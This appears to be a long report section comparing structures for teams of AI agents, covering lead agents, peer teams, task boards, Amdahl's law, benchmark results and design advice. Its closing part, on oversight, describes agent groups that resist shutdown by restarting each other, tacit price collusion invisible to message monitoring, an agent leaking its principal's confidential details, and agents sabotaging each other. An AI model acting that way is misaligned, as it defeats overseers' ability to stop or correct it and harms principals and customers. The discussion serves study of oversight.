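The choice between a lead agent and a peer team mattered much less than the task. On all five sets, the two were within about five percentage points of each other. On the software bugs, where each of eight models attempted only 20, the gap was about two bugs out of 160. On a sixth set, made up of command-line tasks, a lead agent reduced success by 19.2%. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but individual results included very large gains and losses.

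#### What the error factors measure

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of team "amplifies" errors. The factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent, compared with 1 for a single agent. This looks like strong evidence for having someone check the work.

However, the factor estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than counting wrong answers. Across four of the sets of tasks, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of only 1.18. For teams in general, this ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues took other measures of coordination into account, the amplification factor did not help to predict success. These figures don't show that a lead agent prevents many failures, though it may well catch mistakes.

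The independent agents also had an unusual handicap, because nobody compared their answers. Even a simple majority vote could have removed some isolated mistakes.

#### A rule for choosing

Kim and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, since a single agent scored 62.9% and the peer team still did better.

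Their full formula picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases they held back for testing. It is much worse at predicting how well a team will do, and explains only about 37% of the variation in success. A simpler version that uses just the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the other 16 terms, which include all the measures of coordination, add very little.

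### Amdahl's law

Even a team that coordinates perfectly can speed up a task only so far. Suppose a task takes one agent ten hours. Nine of those hours are work that agents can share, and the other hour is a chain of steps that one agent has to do in order. Five agents need 1 + 9/5 = 2.8 hours, so they are about 3.6 times as fast. A hundred agents need 1.09 hours. No number of agents can finish in less than an hour, so the speedup can never exceed ten.

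This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for computers with several processors. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *s* agents, the greatest possible speedup is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of work that agents can divide | 2 agents | 5 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2 |
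| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The law does not account for coordination overhead, so real teams should fall below these figures. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave teams of one to five agents three programming jobs: writing a mathematics library, analysing data and drawing an image. Each job had 20 parts, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

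In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the parts before the agents started. In the second, the agents chose their own parts and could message each other.

| | Parts assigned beforehand | Agents chose their parts |
|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

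A speedup of 0.88 means that the team took about 14% longer than one agent. Agents that chose their own parts edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, and started parts that depended on unfinished ones. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that when an agent was slow, the others could take over its remaining work, whereas a slow agent with fixed assignments held everybody up.

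When most parts depended on other parts, teams whose parts were assigned beforehand still used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

This experiment is strong evidence that dividing the work badly can cancel the benefit of extra agents, but it didn't test lead agents. The researchers, who already knew every dependency, assigned the work themselves, so the team spent no effort on it. A lead agent would have had to work out the dependencies and might have got some wrong. The teams that chose their own parts also had nothing to stop two agents from editing the same file. The teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had better records of who was doing what, so 0.88 doesn't apply to every peer team.

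One remedy is to let only one agent write. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, found little use for groups of agents that all write code at once, because they make conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. The company has had more success when several agents contribute ideas or checks and one makes all the changes.

### Taking turns

Mieczkowski and colleagues' peer teams struggled partly because the agents all worked at the same time. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested what happens when agents take turns instead. The study covers more than 25,000 runs with 8 models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and 8 coordination protocols, four of which it reports in detail.

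Under the Coordinator protocol, one agent assigns roles to the others, which then work simultaneously. Under Sequential, agents take turns in a fixed order, and each reads its predecessors' finished work before choosing a role or staying out. Under Broadcast, agents announce their intended roles and then all work simultaneously. Under Shared, agents choose roles simultaneously, knowing only which roles agents took on earlier tasks.

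The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. An AI judge scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | Who sets the roles | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The lead agent | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, after reading earlier work | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after reading others' intentions | 0.510 | – |
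| Shared | Each agent, from past roles | 0.503 | – |

Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared in the first test and 14% higher than Coordinator in the second. Two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, also did about 12% better with Sequential than with Coordinator. The best results came from fixing the agents' order and leaving their roles open. Dochkina calls this the "endogeneity paradox", because one might expect that either more or less endogenous structure, meaning structure that comes from the agents themselves, would always be better.

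The result is less paradoxical if the main problem is duplication. Agents under Shared can't tell what the others are choosing, so several may pick the same role and leave another unfilled. An agent that goes last can see what the others have done and fill a gap.

Agents under Sequential can read each other's finished work, while those under Coordinator work in parallel and can't, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from freedom to choose a role. Separating the two explanations would require a team whose agents take turns but have their roles assigned by a lead agent, and none of the four protocols works this way.

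The results also don't fully support the title's advice to drop the hierarchy. In the first test, the team with a lead agent scored at least 25% higher than both teams whose agents chose simultaneously. Sequential has no agent in charge, but it still relies on central design because somebody has to set the order.

Dochkina found that weaker models can do worse with more freedom. In another test, with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. But GLM-5 also did better with Sequential than with Coordinator, so the models don't divide simply into those that can organise themselves and those that can't.

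The study found no significant difference in quality between teams of 64 and 256 agents. This is weak evidence that large teams coordinate well, because the tasks had only three to five steps and the teams already scored about 0.96. In the teams of 256, around 45% of agents contributed nothing.

Another difficulty is that no person checked the scores, and Dochkina acknowledges that AI judges may prefer longer answers. In one part of the study, the small model GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689, which makes it doubtful that the scores always reflect the quality of the work.

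### Teams that software designs

A developer can also have software design a team for each task instead of choosing a protocol. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with a much simpler method, in which one model answers the same question five times and the most common answer becomes the final one. The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on science questions, advanced mathematics, software bugs and web research.

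Voting usually did as well as the designed teams or better, and the teams cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where teams running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made significant gains. Voting on five separate answers involves no coordination during the work, so the result also suggests that Kim and colleagues' independent agents might have done much better if somebody had compared their answers.

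Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined why the teams added so little. In one system, the agents agreed immediately and unanimously about 70% of the time with GPT-4o, and more than 90% of the time with GPT-5. Accuracy was 53.4% when the agents had specialist roles and 54.4% when every agent was just an "assistant". In a second system, the agent meant to pick the best of several answers favoured those early in the list. A third system searched through possible team designs. Half of its 14 final choices ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is almost the same as the voting method the system was supposed to improve on.

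They also built a set of puzzles that ought to suit a team, called Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning, or SMFR. Suppose an investor bought shares at $50 and wants an 8% profit. An agent has to find the purchase in a long table of prices, calculate the $54 target, and find the days on which the share reached it. It repeats this for each investor and then works out who reached their target first or last. Different agents can handle different investors, and none needs the whole table.

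GPT-5 solved 57.0% of these puzzles by voting. The best automatically designed team added about six percentage points at almost twice the cost. A team the researchers designed themselves solved 96.5% at about the same cost as voting. In this team, one agent turns the puzzle into a structured list of jobs, some agents look up figures, and others calculate. An ordinary computer program hands out the jobs and picks the winner.

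The result shows how much a good division of labour can help, but the program may account for much of the gain, because it never omits an investor or compares two dates wrongly. It also did what a lead agent usually does, so central control worked very well without a language model in charge. The design raised GPT-OSS-120B only from 26.1% to 36.1% and didn't help GPT-4o, which made too many mistakes in reading and arithmetic.

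### Between a lead agent and a peer team

Those six systems are all centralised, so they can't show whether decentralised teams would have done better. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared centralised and decentralised teams, along with 13 settings in between, on several kinds of question, including the SMFR puzzles. Every team had the same five agents and ran on the model Qwen3-Next-80B.

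In the most centralised setting, a lead agent receives the whole problem, plans the work, chooses agents to do it and reviews their results. In the most decentralised setting, the problem goes to a network of agents, and whichever agent holds it can solve it, split it or pass it on. In the intermediate settings, a coordinator first splits the problem into pieces, then uses a weighted random choice to assign each piece to one of these two systems.

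A single parameter from 0 to 1 sets both the size of the pieces and the chance that each one goes to the decentralised system. Up to 0.5, the pieces are small and the chance rises from almost zero to 100%. Just above 0.5, the pieces become larger and the chance drops back to almost zero, then rises again. At both 0.25 and 0.75, for example, each system gets about half the pieces, but the pieces are larger at 0.75.

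An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of the six cases. The decentralised extreme scored far higher than the central one on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles (0.953 against 0.217), but lower on SMFR (0.042 against 0.243).

These gaps don't isolate the effect of a lead agent, because the two systems are different programs with different instructions and ways of storing experience. The dial's extreme settings also skip the coordinator, so the problem isn't split first and the answers aren't combined in the usual way. Moving the dial from 0 to 0.0001 still sends almost everything to the central system, but accuracy on BBH rises from 0.217 to 0.750.

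A fairer comparison is between two settings that both split the problem into small pieces. One sends practically all of the pieces to the central system (0.0001), and the other sends all of them to the decentralised system (0.5).

| Test | Whole problem, central | Whole problem, decentralised | Small pieces, central | Small pieces, decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.217 | 0.953 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
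| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.619 | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions), after practice on BBH | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 0.705 | 0.643 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.633 | 0.698 |
| SMFR (financial puzzles) | 0.243 | 0.042 | 0.411 | 0.344 |

With larger pieces, the central system did better in five of the six cases, though in one by only 0.002. With smaller pieces, the decentralised system did better in three cases, worse in two and the same in one. The gap fell from 74 percentage points to 13 on BBH, and from 20 to 7 on SMFR. Neither system is reliably better, and the results of both depend on how someone has divided the problem.

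Intermediate settings were usually best, but Peng and colleagues say their results don't show that mixing the two systems causes the gains. The best setting was almost entirely central for SMFR (0.0001) and entirely decentralised for MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH (0.5). Intermediate settings also had 13 chances to produce the highest score while the extremes had two, and each average comes from only two or three runs.

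### Equal budgets

A team of five agents can look better than one agent simply because it does five times as much work. Suppose a single agent's attempt to fix a bug uses 20,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, and a test shows whether the fix works. A team of five that uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time looks twice as good. But the single agent could have used 100,000 tokens to make five attempts. If those attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 92% of the time, so the team's coordination would have made things worse.

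Each extra attempt also helps less than the last. Five more would raise the chance of success only from 92% to 99%, for twice the tokens. Adding agents that talk to each other can even reduce accuracy. *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) reports that accuracy in a simple group game peaked early as agents joined and then fell, because later agents added more division than useful information.

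Attempts by copies of one model are not really independent, so 92% is optimistic. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents on a programming project at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents this similar will often make the same mistake, and neither a vote nor a second attempt will remove it.

It is hard to give a single agent and a team equal resources. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) points out that adding agents changes both the budget and the information each agent sees. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps, but they estimated that teams still needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. A shortage of tokens overall therefore can't explain why their teams did much worse at crafting, though each agent did have a smaller share.

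The large gains in financial analysis are weaker evidence that coordination helps. A lead agent raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, but independent agents, which never exchanged a message, raised it to about 55%. About 70% of the improvement was therefore available without any coordination during the work, just by having more agents look at the problem.

Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents that chose their own parts used more tokens than a single agent and usually took longer, so an equal budget would make them look worse. Dochkina's Sequential and Coordinator teams made almost the same number of model calls, 16 and 17. But when 16 agents take turns and each reads all the work before its own, the team reads up to 120 finished contributions in total, and nobody adjusted for that. Jwalapuram and colleagues' voting method won with a much smaller budget than the designed teams had. Jwalapuram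 and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, which found that single agents beat teams at multi-step reasoning when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities shows that a comparison can be unfair even when the budget is fair. The coordinating agents found more vulnerabilities per token only because they could search outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. They found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found.

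The coordinating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. This may have helped them, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. To find out, Anthropic would need to let independent agents search the same places with the same number of tokens.

Comparing teams at equal token use is not always the right standard, either. Someone waiting for an urgent repair may be willing to pay for five times the tokens to get it in half the time, but a developer running thousands of routine jobs overnight would not.

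### Newer models

Better models could make teams either more or less useful. If Kim and colleagues' threshold of 45% is roughly right, a team stops being worth using for a task once a single agent is good enough at it. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that one GPT-5 agent with voting reliably beat the most elaborate teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half as many tokens. But stronger models may also be better at working together. In the same study, an expert-designed team improved GPT-5's results far more than those of the weaker models.

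Anthropic tested this second effect by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups received only an instruction to form teams. Others received a list of roles. In a third set, one agent was "CEO" and the rest had to take assignments from it. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

How the agents worked depended heavily on the model. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by each keeping to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while working on the same files. Merging more changes did not produce a better game, but newer models might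 still avoid many of the conflicts that slowed down Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams, which ran on Sonnet 4.6.

A much larger team of agents has since succeeded at a harder task. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the OpenAI researcher about the company's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年* (许), a Chinese-language account of the interview, reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and used about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

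Brown said that such agents can divide up tasks among themselves, check each other's work and set up layers of coordination. But he attributed at most 10% of the success to using many agents, and most of it to a very capable general model. He also said that the work doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of agents, because they repeat work, spend effort communicating and each have only part of the context. The 10% figure is an informal judgement by someone who knows the system well, since OpenAI did not run the same model as a single agent with 130 billion tokens for comparison.

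Brown expects less of a speedup in machine-learning research, where scientists often have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next. By Amdahl's law, if experiments that must run in order take up half of a project's time, adding agents can at most double its speed, even if they think instantly.

Few of the teams in these comparisons had trained together. Joint training helped Chen and colleagues' pairs a great deal, so the results may understate what agents can do. Training might teach agents not to edit the same file or repeat each other's work, but it can't remove a dependency between two steps, so the losses on sequential tasks are likely to outlast those from poor teamwork.

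## Choosing a structure for a collection of AI agents

No structure did best on every task in these experiments. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005), which covers teams of software agents built before language models existed, describes nine forms of organisation, including hierarchies, markets and short-lived coalitions, and reports that researchers generally agreed none of them suits every situation. A designer therefore has to start from the task: how its parts depend on each other, where the information is, whom the agents serve, how easily somebody can check the results, and how much harm a mistake would do.

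### One agent or several

A team usually costs more than one agent, so it is worth using only if its results justify the extra cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four settings. Before choosing a team, a designer should work out the cost of letting one agent reason for longer instead.

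Companies often end up with several agents for reasons unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes firms where each department builds its own agent, so the system copies the organisation chart. One firm used a dozen specialist agents for a single customer service, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. In several such cases, one agent that loaded instructions and tools only when needed did better, often for less money. Anthropic would add agents when one agent has so much text to keep track of that its work gets measurably worse, when several jobs can run at once and nobody needs the working notes afterwards, or when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

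| Situation | Structure to try first |
|---|---|
| One agent can hold all the information, or each step needs the one before | One agent |
| The work splits into short parts whose results somebody has to combine | A lead agent |
| There are many independent tasks and a cheap way to check them | A peer team with a task board |
| Agents know things about their own costs or abilities that the designer can't find out | Bidding |
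| Tasks depend on each other within groups but rarely between them | A mixture, with one agent or lead per group and a shared record between groups |

When one agent isn't enough, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with a lead agent, which it says handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. Current models also seem to suit this structure. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle as long-lived peers with no hierarchy.

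Bidding adds little in a team of copies of one model, because the copies all have the same abilities and a task board already shows which of them are free.

### How the tasks depend on each other

A task board is a shared list from which agents claim work. It suits jobs such as moving a large program to a new framework one service at a time, because each agent can stay with a service and learn how it works. A lead agent is better for reviewing a code change, because it can assign short checks on security, tests and style and then combine the findings. If each step depends on the one before, or if two parts have to change together, one agent should normally do the whole job.

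Large projects usually contain all of these. Horling and Lesser describe nested groups, called holarchies, in which each group decides for itself how to meet a request and the rest of the organisation doesn't need to know how. This suits work that splits into nearly independent parts, but makes the performance of the whole hard to predict. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, ran the same ten agents as one group and as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task.

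A designer doesn't always know the tasks in advance. In *Agensh* (2026), a system for up to 1,024 agents, the workers find the tasks themselves. Each worker reads the latest shared results, proposes a task and announces its scope, does the work, checks it against the task's criteria, merges it, and starts again.

Agents that choose their own tasks may leave some undone. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with projects that had three compulsory steps, each with a reward and a time cost. The experimenters told the agents to seek rewards but also to consider the system's interest. When one or two steps paid very little for the time they took, projects remained unfinished after five rounds. The result is little evidence about agents that haven't been told to seek rewards, but a task board that rewards agents needs a rule for leftover tasks. A lead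 could assign them, or the reward could rise until an agent takes them.

### Where the information lies

Tests at the clinic described earlier, where AI agents booked urgent patients, show that success can depend heavily on getting the facts into one place. Paliskara and colleagues found that when callers gave all the facts about a patient in one call, teams running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.8% of the time, against 96.8% for a single coordinator. When the same facts arrived over two to five calls, the coordinator succeeded 92.6% of the time, but the teams only 56.9%. Teams running on Opus 5 trailed their coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both cases, so scattered facts were not their main difficulty.

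If the information won't fit in one agent's context, the choice is mainly between a lead agent and a shared record. A lead works well if the parts of the task rarely affect each other. But suppose an agent checking security finds a login flaw that changes what another agent should conclude about the program's design. The lead has to notice the connection and pass on the right details, and after several such handovers some will probably be missing. With a shared record, the second agent can read the finding directly.

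A shared record needs a stopping rule. Otherwise two agents may keep replying to each other's posts, using tokens without making progress. Anthropic suggests a time limit, a rule that work ends after several rounds without a new finding, or one agent assigned to decide when the answer is good enough.

A designer also can't count on agents to look for information they lack. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private documents and tools. Agents with a complete directory of their peers often contacted none of them unless the task named the documents that a peer held. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not received an expert's report, although a peer it had never contacted had the report. If the designer knows what each agent holds, telling the agents is an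 easy remedy.

### Whom the agents serve

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A designer can pick whichever structure produces the best result if all the agents share one principal. When there are several principals, a single coordinator may still produce the best result, but a buyer and a seller, for example, wouldn't agree to share one. They need rules that both accept and that software can enforce, such as an order of priority or an auction.

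Such rules can work without honest agents. In a sealed-bid auction that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, agents that tried to deceive gained nothing, because the sale went to the highest authorised bid. Open negotiation went less well. Of 175 valid contracts that agents negotiated, 73 could have been improved for one side without making the other worse off.

The group's result can also hide an agent's failure to serve its principal. In a dispute over a service outage, the agents for a vendor and its client both filed a settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had told the client confidential details about the cause of the outage, and it scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. When agents serve different principals, the designer therefore has to judge each agent by how well it served its own principal.

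### How cheaply somebody can check the results

Decentralised structures are much safer when checks are reliable and easy to run. Any agent could add to the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem because Lean rejected whatever was wrong, so nobody had to decide which agents to trust. Where no such test exists, a designer can write explicit criteria and have a second agent apply them. Anthropic warns that a checker asked only whether the work is "good" will approve almost anything.

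Checking agents' factual claims has to be a fixed step in the process. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked a peer's factual claim against a source unless software forced the check. A lead agent has the same weakness, since it normally receives its helpers' results without seeing how they got them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats this as a version of a problem economists study, in which an employee knows more about the work than the employer does.

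Discussion among agents is a poor substitute for a test. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasts that went wrong. In one, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority gave in. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones made a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, agents looking for consensus settled near the midpoint. These are single cases, but they suggest that a reviewer should form a view before reading anyone else's.

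### Twenty agents and 200 tasks

Suppose twenty agents have 200 independent tasks that take ten minutes each. If no agent waited or repeated work, they would finish in 100 minutes.

If a lead needs a minute to make each assignment, it makes the last one after 200 minutes, and the job ends ten minutes later. Since each task takes ten minutes, the lead can keep only ten agents busy, and the other ten don't speed up the job. If it hands out tasks in batches of ten, it finishes assigning after 20 minutes, and the last agent finishes 100 minutes after that. With a task board, agents don't have to wait for a lead, but they might repeat, say, 15% of the work because their claims sometimes clash.

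| Arrangement | Minutes until the job is done | Total minutes of agent time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Lead, one task at a time | 210 | 2,200 |
| Lead, ten tasks at a time | 120 | 2,020 |
| Task board | 115 | 2,300 |

The board is five minutes faster than the lead with batches but uses 14% more agent time, so a designer would choose the board to finish sooner and the lead to use less agent time. If agents repeated more than 20% of the work, the lead would be better on both measures. The board handles uneven tasks better. If one batch contained ten tasks of 15 minutes each, the lead's schedule could stretch to 170 minutes while the other agents sat idle. On the board, the agents would share the extra work and finish about three minutes later than they otherwise would.

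#### Adding dependencies

Suppose instead that the tasks form twenty chains of ten, with each task building on the one before. The lead can give every agent a whole chain and still finish in 120 minutes. With the board, different agents may pick up successive tasks in a chain. If each new agent spends four minutes reading what the last one did, the nine handovers in a chain and the repeated work bring the job to about 156 minutes, so the lead is clearly better.

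A designer who knows the chains could list each one on the board as a single item. But two agents could then claim the same chain and waste 100 minutes, so the board would also have to reject second claims. This structure combines central and decentralised coordination, because the designer divides the work beforehand and the agents allocate it among themselves.

If all 200 tasks form one chain, a team saves no time. One agent needs 2,000 minutes, and having agents take turns would add as many as 199 handovers, or another 796 minutes. Even a short chain can determine how long the job takes. If 13 tasks have to follow one another and the rest are independent, the chain takes 130 minutes, which is longer than the board or the batches needed for the whole job. The designer should give the chain to one agent at the start and worry less about how the others are organised.

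#### Raising the cost of an error

Now suppose that agent time costs 10 cents a minute and that 5% of the tasks, or ten, contain an error. Another agent can check a task in two minutes and finds 80% of errors. Checking every task costs $40 and redoing the eight found to be wrong costs $8, so removing each error costs $6. If an error does $1 of damage, the designer should skip the checks. If it does $1,000 of damage, the two remaining errors will cost far more than all the agents' time, and the five-minute difference between a board and a lead hardly matters. The agents can still claim their own tasks, but every result should pass a strong test that they don't control before it goes out.

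The kind of harm also affects who should interpret the goal. Suppose a lead has a 1% chance of misreading it, and so does each of twenty peers, independently. Either arrangement spoils two of the 200 tasks on average. A misreading by the lead spoils all 200, whereas a misreading by one peer spoils only its own ten, but there is an 18% chance that at least one peer misreads the goal. The lead is therefore safer if a single misreading could do serious harm, for example by deleting a customer's data, and the peers are safer if the user can tolerate a few bad results but not a total failure. But if the peers are copies that read the same instructions, they may all misread them together, which would remove their advantage.

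### How teams fail in practice

A designer who has chosen a structure still has to find out why it goes wrong. The best-known guide is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They identified 14 types of failure in records of what agents wrote and did, and built an AI judge that labels new records with these types.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
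| Design of the system | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying an assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation's history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting a conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

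The labels are more useful than a success rate because they help designers choose a repair. A team that often repeats steps may need a better record of finished work, while one that stops too early needs a clearer test of completion. Working with IBM, Cemri and colleagues applied the taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, to show where the agents' runs failed.

But a label describes a symptom, which can have several causes. In Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, for example, agents seemed to ignore their peers' input when the real problem was that messages arrived late. Cemri and colleagues concluded from two case studies that these failures need more complex solutions than the ones they had tried.

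MAST also mostly covers agents with a shared goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents with separate principals and needed 20 types to classify the agents' failures, including leaking private information, colluding, and filing records that contradict the other side's.

### What carries over from human organisations

Many of the failures in the table also happen in offices. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, an INSEAD working paper, proposes a theory that any group with a goal has to solve the same basic problems, whether its members are people or programs. It reports that the failures in 1,642 records labelled with an existing taxonomy fall "almost perfectly" under these problems. It leaves open which solutions will work for AI.

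Puranam, Oliver Alexy and Markus Reitzig (2014) give a well-known list of four such problems: dividing a goal into tasks, allocating the tasks, rewarding the members and giving them the information they need. Disobeying a role would then be a failure of allocation, and withholding a finding a failure of information. Failed checks fit the list only if checking counts as part of providing information. None of MAST's 14 failure types is plainly about rewards, which take up much of the theory of human organisations.

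Categories this broad could cover most of what goes wrong in any group, so a good fit is weak evidence that the theory applies to AI agents. The evidence would be stronger if the theory predicted which changes would help. Lattimer and colleagues tried this with 23 very hard mathematics problems. Agents that worked together tended to settle on one line of reasoning too soon, much like human groups with groupthink. So the researchers designed an organisation that first explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer. Independent agents solved 8 of the problems, a team of four solved 13, and this organisation solved 18. The gain is large, even if chance accounts for part of it. But it doesn't show that management theory was essential, because computer scientists have long used search methods that keep several alternatives open.

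Designers of AI agents also have options that human managers don't. Horling and Lesser describe agents that copy themselves when they are overloaded. In the example of 200 tasks, a second copy of the lead would keep all twenty agents busy, and the job would take 110 minutes even with one assignment at a time. A firm that hired a second manager would need months to train them, whereas a copy can start with everything the original knows. Developers can also save a team's state and run the same task again under a different structure. Companies can't do this, so developers have much less need than managers to rely on theory when they choose a structure.

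Advice for human organisations applies poorly to AI agents when it depends on independent judgement. Organisations use second opinions, committees and audits because different people tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Lattimer and colleagues add that agents tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong.

The checker in the example missed a fifth of the errors. Three checkers with independent judgement would all miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. But if 15% of errors are of a kind that every copy of the model misses, adding more copies cannot bring the miss rate below 15%. Adding a different model may help, as may an ordinary program that runs a test. Before relying on a team of checkers, designers can plant known errors in the work and count how many all the checkers miss.

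## Overseeing AI agents when no single one holds the plan

Planting errors in one agent's work tests how well checkers catch mistakes, but a group can fail even when each agent's work would pass its check. Suppose 40 purchasing agents at one company may each spend up to $1,000 without approval. A stock record shows that a machine part is running out, and all 40 agents read it within a few minutes and each order $900 worth. The company needed only one of these orders but has spent $36,000. An auditor who examines any single order will find a real shortage, a fair price and an agent that stayed within its spending limit.

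Stopping a group raises the same difficulty. Suppose each agent in a team shuts down when told to, but must also restart any teammate that goes offline. Each agent would pass a shutdown test if tested alone, yet someone who stops them one at a time may never finish. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group.

An overseer therefore has to test the whole group working together, which takes a lot of effort. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of possible situations grows steeply with the number of agents. The same starting point can also lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each run. The agents or the links between them may then change after the test.

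### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as the purchasing agents did. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the three agents that sabotaged each other over which programming language to use. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

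Better-behaved agents would not prevent all of these failures. Hammond and colleagues note that agents can conflict even when each faithfully serves the people it works for, if those people want incompatible things.

AI agents can collude without communicating. Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs them $6 a unit, to 100 customers a day who buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $10, each sells 50 units and makes $200 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $9 sells to all 100 customers and makes $300. But if its rival matches the cut the next day, both make only $150 a day from then on. The agent gains an extra $100 once and then loses $50 a day, so by the third day of matching it has made less than if it had kept its price at $10.

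Each agent can work this out from past prices and decide to stay at $10. If the rival matches a cut within a minute, the cut earns only about 7 cents in extra profit, so faster agents can make high prices easier to sustain. Reid and colleagues cite evidence of this from simpler pricing software at German petrol stations. After stations adopted the software, margins rose by about 36% where two or three of them competed, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate.

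Such sellers send each other no messages, so monitoring their communications would reveal nothing wrong. The evidence is in the pattern of prices across the market. The sellers' owners have little reason to look for it, because they profit from the high prices at customers' expense.

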